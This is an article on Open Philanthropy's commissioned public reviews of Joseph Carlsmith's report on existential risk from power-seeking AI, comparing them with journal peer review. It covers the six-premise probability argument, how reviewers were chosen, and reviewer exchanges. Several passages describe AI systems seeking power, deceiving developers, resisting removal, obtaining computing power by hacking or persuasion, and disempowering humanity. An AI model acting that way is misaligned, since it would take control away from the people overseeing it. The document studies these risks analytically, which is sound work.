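# Commissioned public reviews of AI risk reports compared with journal peer review

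## The 2021 report and the decision to have it reviewed in public

In 2021 the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review a draft report by Joseph Carlsmith, a member of its staff, on whether advanced AI systems could permanently take power away from humanity. Most of the reviewers agreed to publish their comments online under their own names. Anyone can now read the report alongside the reviews, the probabilities each reviewer gave for the steps of the argument, and Carlsmith's replies.

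Research is not usually checked this way. In journal peer review, an author sends a manuscript to a journal, and an editor picks a few experts, usually anonymous, who recommend accepting it, asking the author to revise and resubmit, or rejecting it. The Unjournal's *Conventional guidelines for referee reports* tells evaluators to leave out these recommendations, because The Unjournal organises evaluations of papers without accepting or rejecting them. Open Philanthropy's approach was closer to The Unjournal's. In a commissioned public review, the body that produced or funded a report asks for the review and publishes it, and no decision to accept or reject the report depends on it. Carlsmith's draft was already public, so there was little left to decide.

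### The organisation and the author

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, finds causes for wealthy donors and directs their money (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of that money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which had given over $4 billion with Open Philanthropy's help by then. Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its grants go to causes including malaria, farm animal welfare, housing policy and, since 2015, AI safety, so its view on whether AI endangers humanity affected where the money went.

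Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2018, according to his old staff page there, *Joe Carlsmith*. When he wrote the report, he belonged to a small team called Worldview Investigations, which examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on the constitution for its AI model, Claude.

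### The terms of the argument

People had argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out one version of the argument as a chain of claims and assigned a probability to each. He chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system must have all three properties. Advanced capability means that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy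 what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but doesn't qualify because its model covers only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance its own objectives.

"Misaligned" has a narrower meaning here than "harmful". It describes behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price has a competence problem instead. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. A PS-misaligned (power-seeking) system seeks power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Suppose a program that runs an electricity grid has faulty objectives, and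 in certain storms it supplies one town and neglects another. That is misaligned, and possibly very harmful, but the program isn't PS-misaligned unless it does something like break into other computers or resist being removed from the grid.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of PS-alignment, which matters for the third premise. A *fully* PS-aligned system would not seek power in this way on any physically possible input. *Practical* PS-alignment is much weaker and requires only that the system not do so on the inputs it will actually receive.

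The usual explanation for why a system with odd objectives would seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because it helps with most goals. Carlsmith's small-scale example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to grab and control nearby blocks and ramps, because doing so helped them win. Carlsmith admits that this environment is very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the players did.

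He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Loosely, it is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction clearly qualifies. It is less obvious that a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control does too, so the argument needs a sixth premise.

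### Six premises and one number

Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, his own probability for the claim. The table lists the premises in shortened form, with the running product of the credences in the last column.

| | By 2070: | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
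| 3 | Building APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use is much harder than building PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and with high impact, say over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
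| 6 | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the report's headline figure of about 5%. (It didn't last: in May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his estimate above 10%.)

Multiplying like this is legitimate only because each credence after the first is conditional. It answers the question "how likely is this, supposing that everything above it is true?" In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

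P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, which is easy to forget when filling in the numbers. Asked only whether AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, a sensible person might say 10% or 15%, and Carlsmith's own figure for premises 1 to 4 all being true is 13.5%. His 65% for premise 4 assumes that people can build these systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make than dangerous ones that look fine. He remarks that the probability goes up a lot once one grants premises 2 and 3. Anyone who enters 10% or 15% for premise 4 counts the doubts about premises 1 to 3 twice, and the final product comes out too small.

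Carlsmith put more thought into some credences than others. Premise 1 gets only a short section, which relies on other people's forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model gave more than 65% to "transformative AI" by 2070, and users of the public forecasting site Metaculus then had a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence. The 20% he withholds from premise 2 is mostly for worlds in which collections of specialised systems do the work and an agent that plans strategically adds little.

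He found premise 3 harder to assess. He expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, at least with methods like today's machine learning, but was much less sure how difficult *practical* PS-alignment would be. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look good enough to deploy. Such a system might pretend to be better behaved than it was, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for. On premise 4, he weighed the warning shots he expected the world to see first, and everyone's strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, against the number of actors involved and his pessimism about international coordination. He gave premise 5 a lower probability, 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the end of human control. He was most confident in premise 6, at 95%, though he said he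 hadn't thought about it very much.

He asked readers to treat all of this as tentative. Using low-end and high-end values for the six premises gave products from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also thought the true figure should be a percentage point or two higher than the product, since a catastrophe of this type could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

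Critics of arguments like this speak of a multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged tendency to reach too low a probability by splitting an event into many steps and multiplying. People may be reluctant to assign 98% to any step, for instance, so each extra step lowers the total. Carlsmith mentioned the problem himself and added an appendix with a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This was a weak check, because he had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions and conceded that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone else would have to assign the probabilities to test whether the structure was lowering the estimate.

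### Why publish it this way

Carlsmith's farewell post of November 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives the fullest account of the team's aims. He recalls that the hypotheses under investigation were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and his report addressed the last of these. At an early meeting, the team agreed on a key goal. A thoughtful outsider who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers should still be able to follow its big-picture views on AI, and then either be persuaded or tell the team where it was going wrong. The model was GiveWell's public write-ups on the cost-effectiveness of charities, such as those distributing bednets against malaria, which few people read closely but others can spot-check. The team expected most of its potential audience not to engage in depth, but bet that making it possible to do so was good for its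 own thinking anyway.

This is one employee's recollection, years later, of a project he came to lead and is proud of. But it agrees with what he wrote in 2021. He wrote then that his main hope was to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively.

Guidance on Open Philanthropy's own site is consistent with this. In it, Muehlhauser, a staff member, gives advice on "reasoning transparency", which means writing so that a reader can tell what supports a claim and how much to trust it. He credits scientific papers with a good deal of this, through methods sections, open data and conflict-of-interest statements, but complains that many say little about how confident their authors are in their various claims, or cite an entire book without a page number. A forum post of April 2022, *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, adds the strategic motive. Even people who agreed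 on wanting to reduce AI risk differed so widely on timelines, the difficulty of alignment and nearly everything else that it was hard to know which goals would help. The advice to researchers was to tackle the big question directly, reach a quantitative answer even if much of it lacked justification, and show rough drafts to others early.

Carlsmith and Muehlhauser give reasons to publish at length, with explicit probabilities, where a suspicious reader can examine the full text. Neither explicitly argues against journals, though Carlsmith comes closest when he says he is glad to have had a philosophical career less constrained by academia. Their reasons suggest, but don't establish, that a journal article seemed unsuitable. A referee judges whether a manuscript meets a standard, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to know at which step a competent reader would disagree with the author, and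 by how much.

In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the draft, one reader objected that a six-step argument with a probability on each step would obscure the truth, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom did not work that way. Carlsmith replied that his aim was humbler than producing great insight. He used numbers to give informal best guesses that people could agree or disagree with in some detail, which is harder when an author writes only "significant probability".

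Carlsmith had already received comments on earlier stages of the report from 22 people, whom he thanks by name. Another reason to seek outside reviewers was that, by his own account, the people he talked to most about AI risk, many of them friends and colleagues, were already concerned about it. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not easily correct.

### From the draft to the last reviews

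Carlsmith put the report online as a Google document headed "Draft: April 2021" and announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April, asking for feedback and stressing that the views were his own and not the institution's. A version later went on the preprint server arXiv. Uncommissioned comments followed. One reader thought that a long study ending in roughly 94% confidence of *no* such catastrophe must contain a mistake of method, and claimed that most AI safety specialists put the risk above 10%. Another disputed that claim and offered a bet. The dispute led to a survey, with results out by 1 June. This was quick, and more than most journal referees prompt, but volunteers write about whatever strikes them, whereas Open Philanthropy could ask its reviewers to go through all six premises.

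The first reviewers filled in their forms that summer. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) was published separately in November, with Carlsmith's replies set into the text. The full collection, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), followed on 16 December. It linked to the reviews whose writers had agreed to publication, with Carlsmith's responses in blue, and included a table of everyone's probabilities and main objections.

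He kept adding reviews to the collection. On 14 October 2022 he added one that the forecaster Eli Lifland had posted on 30 September, and on 10 July 2023 he added one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Both came after the note of May 2022, when the report's author no longer held the 5% estimate that his six credences produced. The last and largest addition, on 18 October 2023, came from 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited them with funding from Open Philanthropy and given them nearly the same survey.

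## How the reviewers were chosen

Good Judgment picks its superforecasters by their scores on past questions. Open Philanthropy had no comparable measure for choosing reviewers for the main collection of reviews, which Carlsmith began publishing in December 2021 and added to until 2023. Of the thirteen people who contributed a review, ten signed theirs, two agreed to anonymous publication, and one declined to make the review public "in this format". Carlsmith describes that reviewer only as an academic economist focused on AI.

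| Reviewer | Field | Post in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | New graduate of Columbia University |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecasting, with a background in philosophy | Researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, London |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
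| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | Forecaster, by 2022 with the group Samotsvety |
| Neel Nanda | Mathematics and AI safety | Recent Cambridge graduate doing research internships |
| Nate Soares | AI alignment | Head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford |
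| David Wallace | Philosophy of physics | University of Pittsburgh |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineering | Engineer on an AI research team |
| Anonymous 2 | Computer science | Academic |
| Unnamed economist | Economics of AI | Academic |

The Future of Humanity Institute, led by Nick Bostrom, studied threats to human survival. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a separate Oxford group of philosophers and economists who studied how to do the most good with limited resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked since the early 2000s on how to keep smarter-than-human AI from harming people, and was known for its pessimism. The Center on Long-Term Risk worried mainly about AI causing suffering on a huge scale.

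Half of the ten named reviewers had trained as philosophers, as had Carlsmith himself.

### Routes onto the list

An early commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, wrote that each reviewer was great but that the selection was surprising, particularly the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers.

Carlsmith answered that people were added to the list in different ways. Open Philanthropy approached a few because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report, some more pessimistic and some more optimistic, and it wanted to understand the best objections. It approached a few others to learn how generally thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react. A few more came after it sent GPI a note saying it was open to reviews from people there. The rest came through "other miscellaneous routes", which he did not describe.

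He didn't say which reviewers came by which route, though some are easy to guess. Soares and Kokotajlo were known pessimists. Garfinkel had questioned the standard arguments, and Carlsmith cites him for it in the report. Tarsney and Thorstad worked at GPI. Aschenbrenner (2021) calls himself "less steeped in the AI debate" in his completed review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which suggests he was one of the thoughtful people with a different background. But he had also written a working paper for GPI, so he may instead have heard about the note.

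Unlike the other invitations, the note to GPI let people volunteer. Someone at the institute who already had an opinion about AI risk, favourable or hostile, was more likely to do so than someone who had never thought about it.

On the missing machine-learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that he would be interested to see more reviews from them, but that understanding their reaction in particular "wasn't our priority here". That is reasonable for some of the premises. Machine-learning researchers have no special authority on whether governments would respond to a trillion-dollar disaster, or whether permanently losing control would be an existential catastrophe. But they do know something about when people might be able to build APS systems and how hard it would be to make those systems safe in practice. Carlsmith had found the difficulty of making them safe especially hard to judge.

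Some machine-learning researchers had commented on earlier stages of the report. Carlsmith thanks 22 people for this early input, including Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, and Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind. All four were interested in AI safety, so they were hardly what the commenter meant by mainstream. Readers cannot see what they told Carlsmith, because Open Philanthropy published only the later, commissioned reviews.

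### Earlier involvement with the report

Two of the published reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares, had already helped with the report, and its acknowledgements thank them for input on earlier stages. Footnotes also thank Garfinkel for discussing what the report should mean by "intelligence" and how far intelligence explains human dominance of the planet.

In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel says the report would surely have changed his views on more points if he hadn't already come across many of them in drafts or in conversation with Carlsmith. His review is therefore a poor guide to how a newcomer would react to the report, but probably a better one to what was still in dispute, since Carlsmith had already had some chance to persuade him.

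Kokotajlo had argued with Carlsmith in public, apparently before he wrote his review. Commenting on the LessWrong post that announced the draft, he called it a good "conservative" (meaning optimistic) case for worrying about AI, and said that its 5% estimate failed a sanity check. He thought Carlsmith would probably grant at least a 10% chance that people would build APS systems by 2035, and that if they did, the chance of catastrophe would be about 50%, because there would be little time for safety research and few useful warnings. Those figures already give a risk of about 5%, which leaves nothing for 2035 to 2070. Carlsmith rejected the 50%. Anyone who had followed this exchange could have predicted the general direction of Kokotajlo's review.

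Lifland and Levinstein could have read the other reviews before writing their own, because theirs joined the collection after the others were public. Lifland had also discussed the report with fellow forecasters. In *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, Lifland (2022) recalls that he expected "tons of skepticism" in that discussion and didn't find it. The reviewers of summer 2021 presumably wrote without seeing one another's answers, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement between a late review and an early one.

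The form told reviewers to email their answers to "nick" at Open Philanthropy, almost certainly Nick Beckstead, whom Carlsmith thanks for "guidance and support throughout the investigation". Journal editors don't usually help to produce the manuscripts they send out for review. If it was Beckstead, he had a reason to want the report to do well, but also a reason to want to know what was wrong with it, since the form said the answers would help to improve the next version.

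### Money

None of the ten named reviewers worked for Open Philanthropy in 2021, but Garfinkel, Soares, Tarsney and Thorstad worked for MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or GPI, which had all received large grants from it. These reviewers might hope that it would fund their employers again. Carlsmith also had links to these organisations, and *Carlsmith CV* lists a doctoral scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute.

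Depending on the funder doesn't seem to have made reviewers go easy on its report or drift towards its estimate. Soares and Thorstad each worked for a grantee, yet Soares gave the highest overall probability of catastrophe in the collection and Thorstad gave the lowest. Thorstad's connection with Carlsmith didn't make him gentler either, though most of that connection came later. He co-edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), which contains Carlsmith's book version of the argument.

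Funding may have had a less visible effect. An institute that studies the long-term future mostly attracts people who think questions like Carlsmith's deserve serious work. Their estimates can differ from his by a factor of a thousand even if they agree that the exercise makes sense. A reviewer from outside such institutes might have said that nobody can assign a useful probability to these events, but a list with many grantees is less likely to include that reviewer.

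It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy paid the first group of reviewers. Neither the instructions on the form nor Carlsmith's post introducing the collection mentions a fee, which is a little odd because he does say that Open Philanthropy funded the superforecasters' reviews.

### What such a list can and cannot show

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the reviews. If the aim is to find faults in an argument, one person who notices a bad inference is enough, and it doesn't matter who employs that person. It makes sense to ask known critics, because they have already spent time working out why they disagree. Earlier involvement can even help, since a reviewer who knows the author's usual replies can skip the objections that those replies answer.

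Asking people from outside the debate also produced a new framing. Aschenbrenner compared a misaligned AI system with a powerful, hostile state and argued that competition generally keeps such agents in check. The LessWrong commenter who had complained about the selection hadn't seen this framing before and enjoyed it. One example isn't much to judge a method by, but finding objections that insiders have stopped noticing or never thought of is a good reason to ask outsiders.

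Open Philanthropy deliberately looked for people on both sides, so the spread in the reviewers' answers partly reflects whom it asked. In the table Carlsmith published with the collection, the twelve overall probabilities average about 17%, counting Soares's "more than 77%" as 77%. Without Soares and Kokotajlo, the average falls to about 6%. The twelve were never supposed to represent any particular population, so nobody can say whether two strong pessimists were too many or too few.

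To learn the opinion of a field, researchers would first have to define the field, for example as everyone who had published at certain conferences. They would then invite all of these people or a random sample, and report how many answered. Carlsmith describes the selection but does not say how many people Open Philanthropy asked or how many refused.

The refusals could matter a good deal, because people who think the whole subject is silly are presumably the least willing to spend days on a long report about it, and academia may have many of them. Thorstad gives some evidence of this in undated forum comments, where he writes that almost all readers of his academic papers are substantially less confident than he is in many of the claims he criticises. He says the most common reason leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism is that referees or editors think the positions he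 attacks are too poor to deserve comment.

Thorstad's example is a paper on power-seeking theorems, which are mathematical results meant to make precise the idea that artificial agents would tend to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) is a GPI working paper on this subject. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected the paper in his example, and worried that publishing a "critical takedown" could lend the arguments legitimacy.

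Thorstad is a committed critic describing his own rejections, mostly by philosophers, so this is weak evidence about what academics in general believe. It also concerns several claims associated with effective altruism, only some of which are about AI. Still, if he is right, the most sceptical reviewer in the collection is relatively open-minded among his colleagues. A reader who takes the range from Thorstad to Soares as the range of informed opinion could then be leaving out a large group of more sceptical academics.

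Open Philanthropy did not necessarily avoid unfriendly reviewers. Thorstad also recalls that it used to commission quite a few academic reviews of its better-known reports, and that not all were enthusiastic. It may just be hard to get a useful review from someone who thinks a report isn't worth reading.

### Withheld names and a withheld review

Open Philanthropy published the reviews only with the reviewers' permission. The instructions at the top of the form didn't mention publication. They said that Open Philanthropy would share the answers with Carlsmith by default, and that reviewers could separately email anything they wanted to keep from him. Some remarks may therefore be missing from the published reviews. Soares gave permission for his comments to appear after light editing.

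The three people who held something back were a software engineer on an AI research team, an academic computer scientist and an academic economist. The philosophers, the forecaster and the people who worked on AI risk all signed. So readers know least about the two published reviewers who were probably closest to the mainstream technical world, which the LessWrong commenter had found missing. Thirteen people are too few to show a pattern, and an employer's rules could explain any single case.

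Nobody has published the reasons, but Thorstad's comments suggest one that might apply to the two academics. He says he leaves his personal probabilities out of his papers because readers would rightly object that the arguments don't support them, and referees would make him remove them. The review form asked for such probabilities. An academic might well be willing to send rough guesses to Open Philanthropy but not to have them appear online under their own name.

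Anonymity protected the reviewers from the public much more than from the author. The form invited them to email or call Carlsmith with questions while they read, so he very likely knew who they were. Open Philanthropy certainly did, so anonymity would not have helped a reviewer who feared offending a funder. Readers have only a short job description of each anonymous reviewer, so they can't check whether the software engineer's team received grants from Open Philanthropy or whether the computer scientist had any background in machine learning.

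The published table also omits the economist's probabilities, but this can't have changed the median much. The middle two of the twelve overall estimates are 2% and 3.5%, so the median would stay between them whatever the thirteenth estimate was. The average could have changed more, since one very high estimate would raise it by several points.

The lack of an economist's reasoning is probably the greater loss. The second premise is about incentives to build APS systems, and much of the case for the fourth depends on competition between developers and on harms that fall on other people. Economists study these subjects, but the collection contains no signed review by a professional economist, though Aschenbrenner had just taken a degree in economics.

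## The review form and the published exchange

Open Philanthropy sent its reviewers a questionnaire of twenty questions to fill in after reading the report. It told them that short answers were fine and that they needn't repeat points already discussed. Reviewers could also send line-by-line comments on a copy of the draft with their name on it. They could ask Carlsmith directly about unclear definitions, which a journal referee can't normally do.

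### Twenty questions

The questions follow the order of the report.

| Part of the form | Questions | What the reviewer had to give |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1–3 | Whether the project makes sense as framed; a summary of the key argument; whether the report is clear, reasonable and convincing |
| Timelines | 4–5 | Objections to the idea of an APS system; a probability for premise 1 |
| Incentives | 6–7 | Whether the reasons are persuasive; a probability for premise 2 |
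| Alignment | 8 | Whether the discussion is persuasive |
| Deployment | 9–10 | Whether the discussion is persuasive; a probability for premise 3 |
| Correction | 11–13 | Whether the discussion is persuasive; probabilities for premises 4 and 5 |
| Catastrophe | 14–15 | Comments; a probability for premise 6 |
| Overall probabilities | 16–18 | Whether any of Carlsmith's figures look unreasonable; an overall probability; final comments |
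| Permissions | 19–20 | Whether Open Philanthropy may publish the answers; whether it may publish the name |

No question on the review form calls for a verdict. Question 3 comes closest, but a reviewer could answer "no" to every part of it without any consequence for the report.

The instructions describe the six claims as "imprecisely operationalized", meaning that there were no exact criteria for whether each had come true. Open Philanthropy wanted only a loose sense of how strongly each reviewer believed them, and preferred even a rough number to words like "plausible" or "significant risk".

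A footnote defines a credence by a choice between two lotteries. Suppose you can have $10,000 if Kanye West is the next president, or $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1. If you would choose the die, you think West's chances are below 10%. You could find your exact credence by varying the odds on the die until you had no preference between the two lotteries. This method suits one-off events, which have no past frequencies to count.

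The definition suits the later premises less well. Money would be worth little to someone AI systems had killed or dispossessed, so a sensible person might bet on the die even while thinking disempowerment quite likely. The definition works only if you imagine that the prize is worth the same either way. The conditional premises also need a rule that cancels the bet if an earlier premise turns out to be false. The footnote covers neither point, though it cites Muehlhauser on some of the complications. Reviewers probably just wrote down a number that felt right.

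Each part from Timelines onward opens with a short recap of Carlsmith's argument, so reviewers didn't have to go back to a very long document. Some recaps also clarify what a premise means. For premise 2, a note explains that if people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. The premise can therefore be true even if nobody particularly wants AI systems that plan strategically.

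Question 2 asked for a summary, to check whether reviewer and author were discussing the same argument. Aschenbrenner more or less skipped it, writing that the argument was clear and that objections had often occurred to him a few paragraphs before Carlsmith answered them. In the answers Open Philanthropy published, Garfinkel restated the argument stage by stage, with the main justification for each stage, and deliberately changed some of the wording so that any misreading would show. Carlsmith replied that this was basically what he had intended, except that he hadn't meant anything as specific as Garfinkel's picture of planning as running internal simulations.

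Garfinkel also used question 4 to propose a shorter definition of an APS system: one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith didn't adopt it because he wanted to include APS systems that gain little power because everyone else's defences have also improved, and to exclude systems that can produce plans for gaining power but don't use them to pursue anything. An exchange like this usually teaches an author more about a definition than a comment that it is "unclear".

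The form is weaker as a way of collecting independent probabilities. It shows Carlsmith's figures only near its end, but the reviewers had just read the report, which also contains them. Aschenbrenner adopted three of the six unchanged, and for two of these he wrote that he would "accept" Carlsmith's number. He may have agreed with them, but a forum reader who later worked out his own figures said he had "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". If Open Philanthropy had also asked reviewers for probabilities before they opened the report, it could have seen how much the report changed their estimates.

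The two questions about permission came last. Open Philanthropy said it preferred to publish reviewers' names to give readers more context, but that anonymity was fine. Someone who filled in the form in order would have finished the review before learning that it might go online, and may have written more frankly as a result.

### From the inbox to the web

Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy passed each finished review to him, and he wrote his replies in the reviewer's document, directly beneath the remarks they answered. Aschenbrenner's form is dated 10 August 2021 and was published with the replies about four months later. The report's front page links to the reviews.

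Each review also has one row in a summary table, which reduces Aschenbrenner's many pages to three objections and seven numbers. In a comment on the post in which Carlsmith released the collection, a reader named Ben West praised the format because it made the different conclusions, and the points they depended on, easy to see. Another reader, Jonas Vollmer, wrote in April 2022 that it would be convenient to have the exact questions behind the probabilities, and guessed that "Timelines" referred to 2070. Someone agreed with him that October. The headings are clear to people who know the form, but a newcomer couldn't learn from the table alone that most of the probabilities are conditional.

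Carlsmith has the last word in Aschenbrenner's document, but some other reviewers answered him in the comments on the LessWrong copy of his post. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who was 80% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for advanced AI should be at least 40% sure about a million times more. Carlsmith had rejected this in his reply because he thought it required him to spread his probability evenly over the whole range. Kokotajlo drew a graph to show how oddly bunched the probabilities would otherwise have to be. Carlsmith conceded that he had read the argument "wrongly, and too quickly", accepted something close to it, and said he would edit his reply. His own figure for a trillion times was 65%, so he could still give a figure below 40% for a million times.

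Garfinkel wrote there that he and Carlsmith still hadn't understood each other about planning, the one point on which Carlsmith had qualified his summary. For Garfinkel, a planner can improve its decision by thinking for longer, without any new learning. AlphaGo can do this while it searches possible continuations of the game, but its neural network alone just produces a move. Carlsmith required only that something like a simulation help determine what the system does, and thought that a network without a separate search could do that in principle. He named the two notions "Joe-planning" and "Ben-planning". They didn't settle which matters more for safety, but they found that they had been using "planning" in two different senses.

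### Would competition keep misaligned AI in check?

Aschenbrenner made his main objection in several pages of general feedback that he put before the twenty questions. He argued that people would find it much easier to stop a misaligned system than Carlsmith supposed. When he reached the question on correction, he referred back to those pages.

In the form that Open Philanthropy published, he describes human society as a collection of "depraved agents", including individuals, groups and nations, that keep one another in check. His near-worst case is China, which he calls a very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and which he says probably seeks power. His milder example is Amazon, which has enormous power and goals that differ from humanity's, but which society still restrains. He expects much the same for AI, because an APS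 system would appear in a world already full of other advanced AI, including specialised programs for defending computer networks, and would meet opposition as soon as it caused trouble.

He anticipated the reply that an APS system would be far cleverer than its opponents. He thought this reply usually assumes what AI researchers call "foom", in which one system improves so suddenly that it leaves everyone else behind. He agreed that people would be doomed if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in today's world.

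Carlsmith answered that he was worried mainly about misaligned systems in general, not a single system taking over the world. He feared that these systems would become much more capable than people, even people who cooperated as well as they realistically could and used every tool they could control. People would then lose power to the systems as a group, even if the systems kept competing with one another.

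He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, which have lost out to humans as a whole even though no human has taken over the world and people and institutions constantly hold one another in check. He also imagined a world of powerful, unconscious AI systems that each try to maximise the clicks on a different website. These systems might be evenly matched and restrain each other, while people could no longer compete with any of them.

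This is a good answer to the examples of China and Amazon. Both consist of people, as do the governments and rivals that restrain them, so humans remain in charge whoever gains the upper hand. We can therefore learn little from them about whether competition among AI systems would protect anyone else. The chimpanzee comparison is also limited, because it shows that rivalry among the strong needn't help the weak, but not that people will become the weak party. Chimpanzees didn't build humans and had no chance to test them or decide which ones to switch on.

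Carlsmith thought the disagreement was about whether people would stay competitive in a world with many advanced systems, and he described two ways they might. They could learn to build aligned APS systems that were as capable as the misaligned ones, which he wrote would be great but might be too difficult. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, better cybersecurity, existing military strength, control of computing power, and useful work extracted from misaligned systems. He considered these mostly a temporary fix, if they worked at all, because the misaligned systems would keep improving.

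Aschenbrenner had much more faith in such advantages. He doubted that it would be very hard to tell one AI system to fight another, for instance by countering its hacking. Carlsmith objected that if the defending system was misaligned too, people would have to control its opportunities and incentives to make it fight as they wanted, which is close to the original alignment problem. People would also be tempted to give it more resources to help it win.

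On computing power, Aschenbrenner suggested using the US Navy to intercept chip shipments and missiles to destroy data centres. Carlsmith agreed that this was helpful to think about, but replied that training uses the most computing power, so an already trained system might not need a large share of the world's chips to be dangerous. He added that the system could get more computing power by hacking, buying it or persuading people to provide it, and that governments might not be sure enough of the danger to attack.

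Aschenbrenner's other main doubt was whether many different systems would all fail in the same way and deceive people together from the start. Carlsmith replied that systems could be misaligned at the same time without working together. For example, if nobody had found out how to align APS systems, everyone who built them would build misaligned ones. He expected a lot of deception in that case, but no grand conspiracy.

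He found it plausible that planning and strategic awareness would give APS systems an edge over narrower AI, but he conceded that this wasn't guaranteed and said it would be a big comfort if they didn't. He also expected that in a slower transition with many powerful systems, people and the weaker misaligned AIs would bargain and trade, which he found reassuring. But he still thought the other advantages would only give people more time. Aschenbrenner expected them to last, or at least to allow a pause after a frightening accident, during which people could use narrower AI to solve the alignment problem. The exchange ends without either of them offering a way to estimate how long the advantages would last.

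The dispute about correction also affected premise 6. Aschenbrenner assumed that people would fight hard against an obviously hostile AI and probably win. He therefore thought that an AI that did take over would most likely be only slightly misaligned, perhaps maximising a country's economic output while neglecting opera. Carlsmith thought that in most worlds where AI took over, people would have wanted to stop it and failed.

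Aschenbrenner gave 20% for premise 5 and 50% for premise 6, where Carlsmith had 40% and 95%. But he noted that under premise 5 he had counted mostly catastrophic disempowerment. Taken literally, this means that he discounted twice for harmless takeovers, and without the second discount his overall estimate would be about 1% instead of 0.5%. Some of the second discount may have reflected his belief that an AI's values might turn out better than ours. He saw the difficulty, and remarked that he found Carlsmith's steps less useful from premise 3 onward because they didn't separate subtle misalignment from the catastrophic kind.

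### Soares's review without the form

Soares avoided this problem by not using the form. He wrote his comments in what he called a "quick-and-dirty" style, and they appeared as a forum post in November 2021. He worked mainly from the three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. Its premises are that it becomes possible to build APS systems, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The third premise covers premises 4 to 6 of the longer version, and the shorter version omits the premise about incentives.

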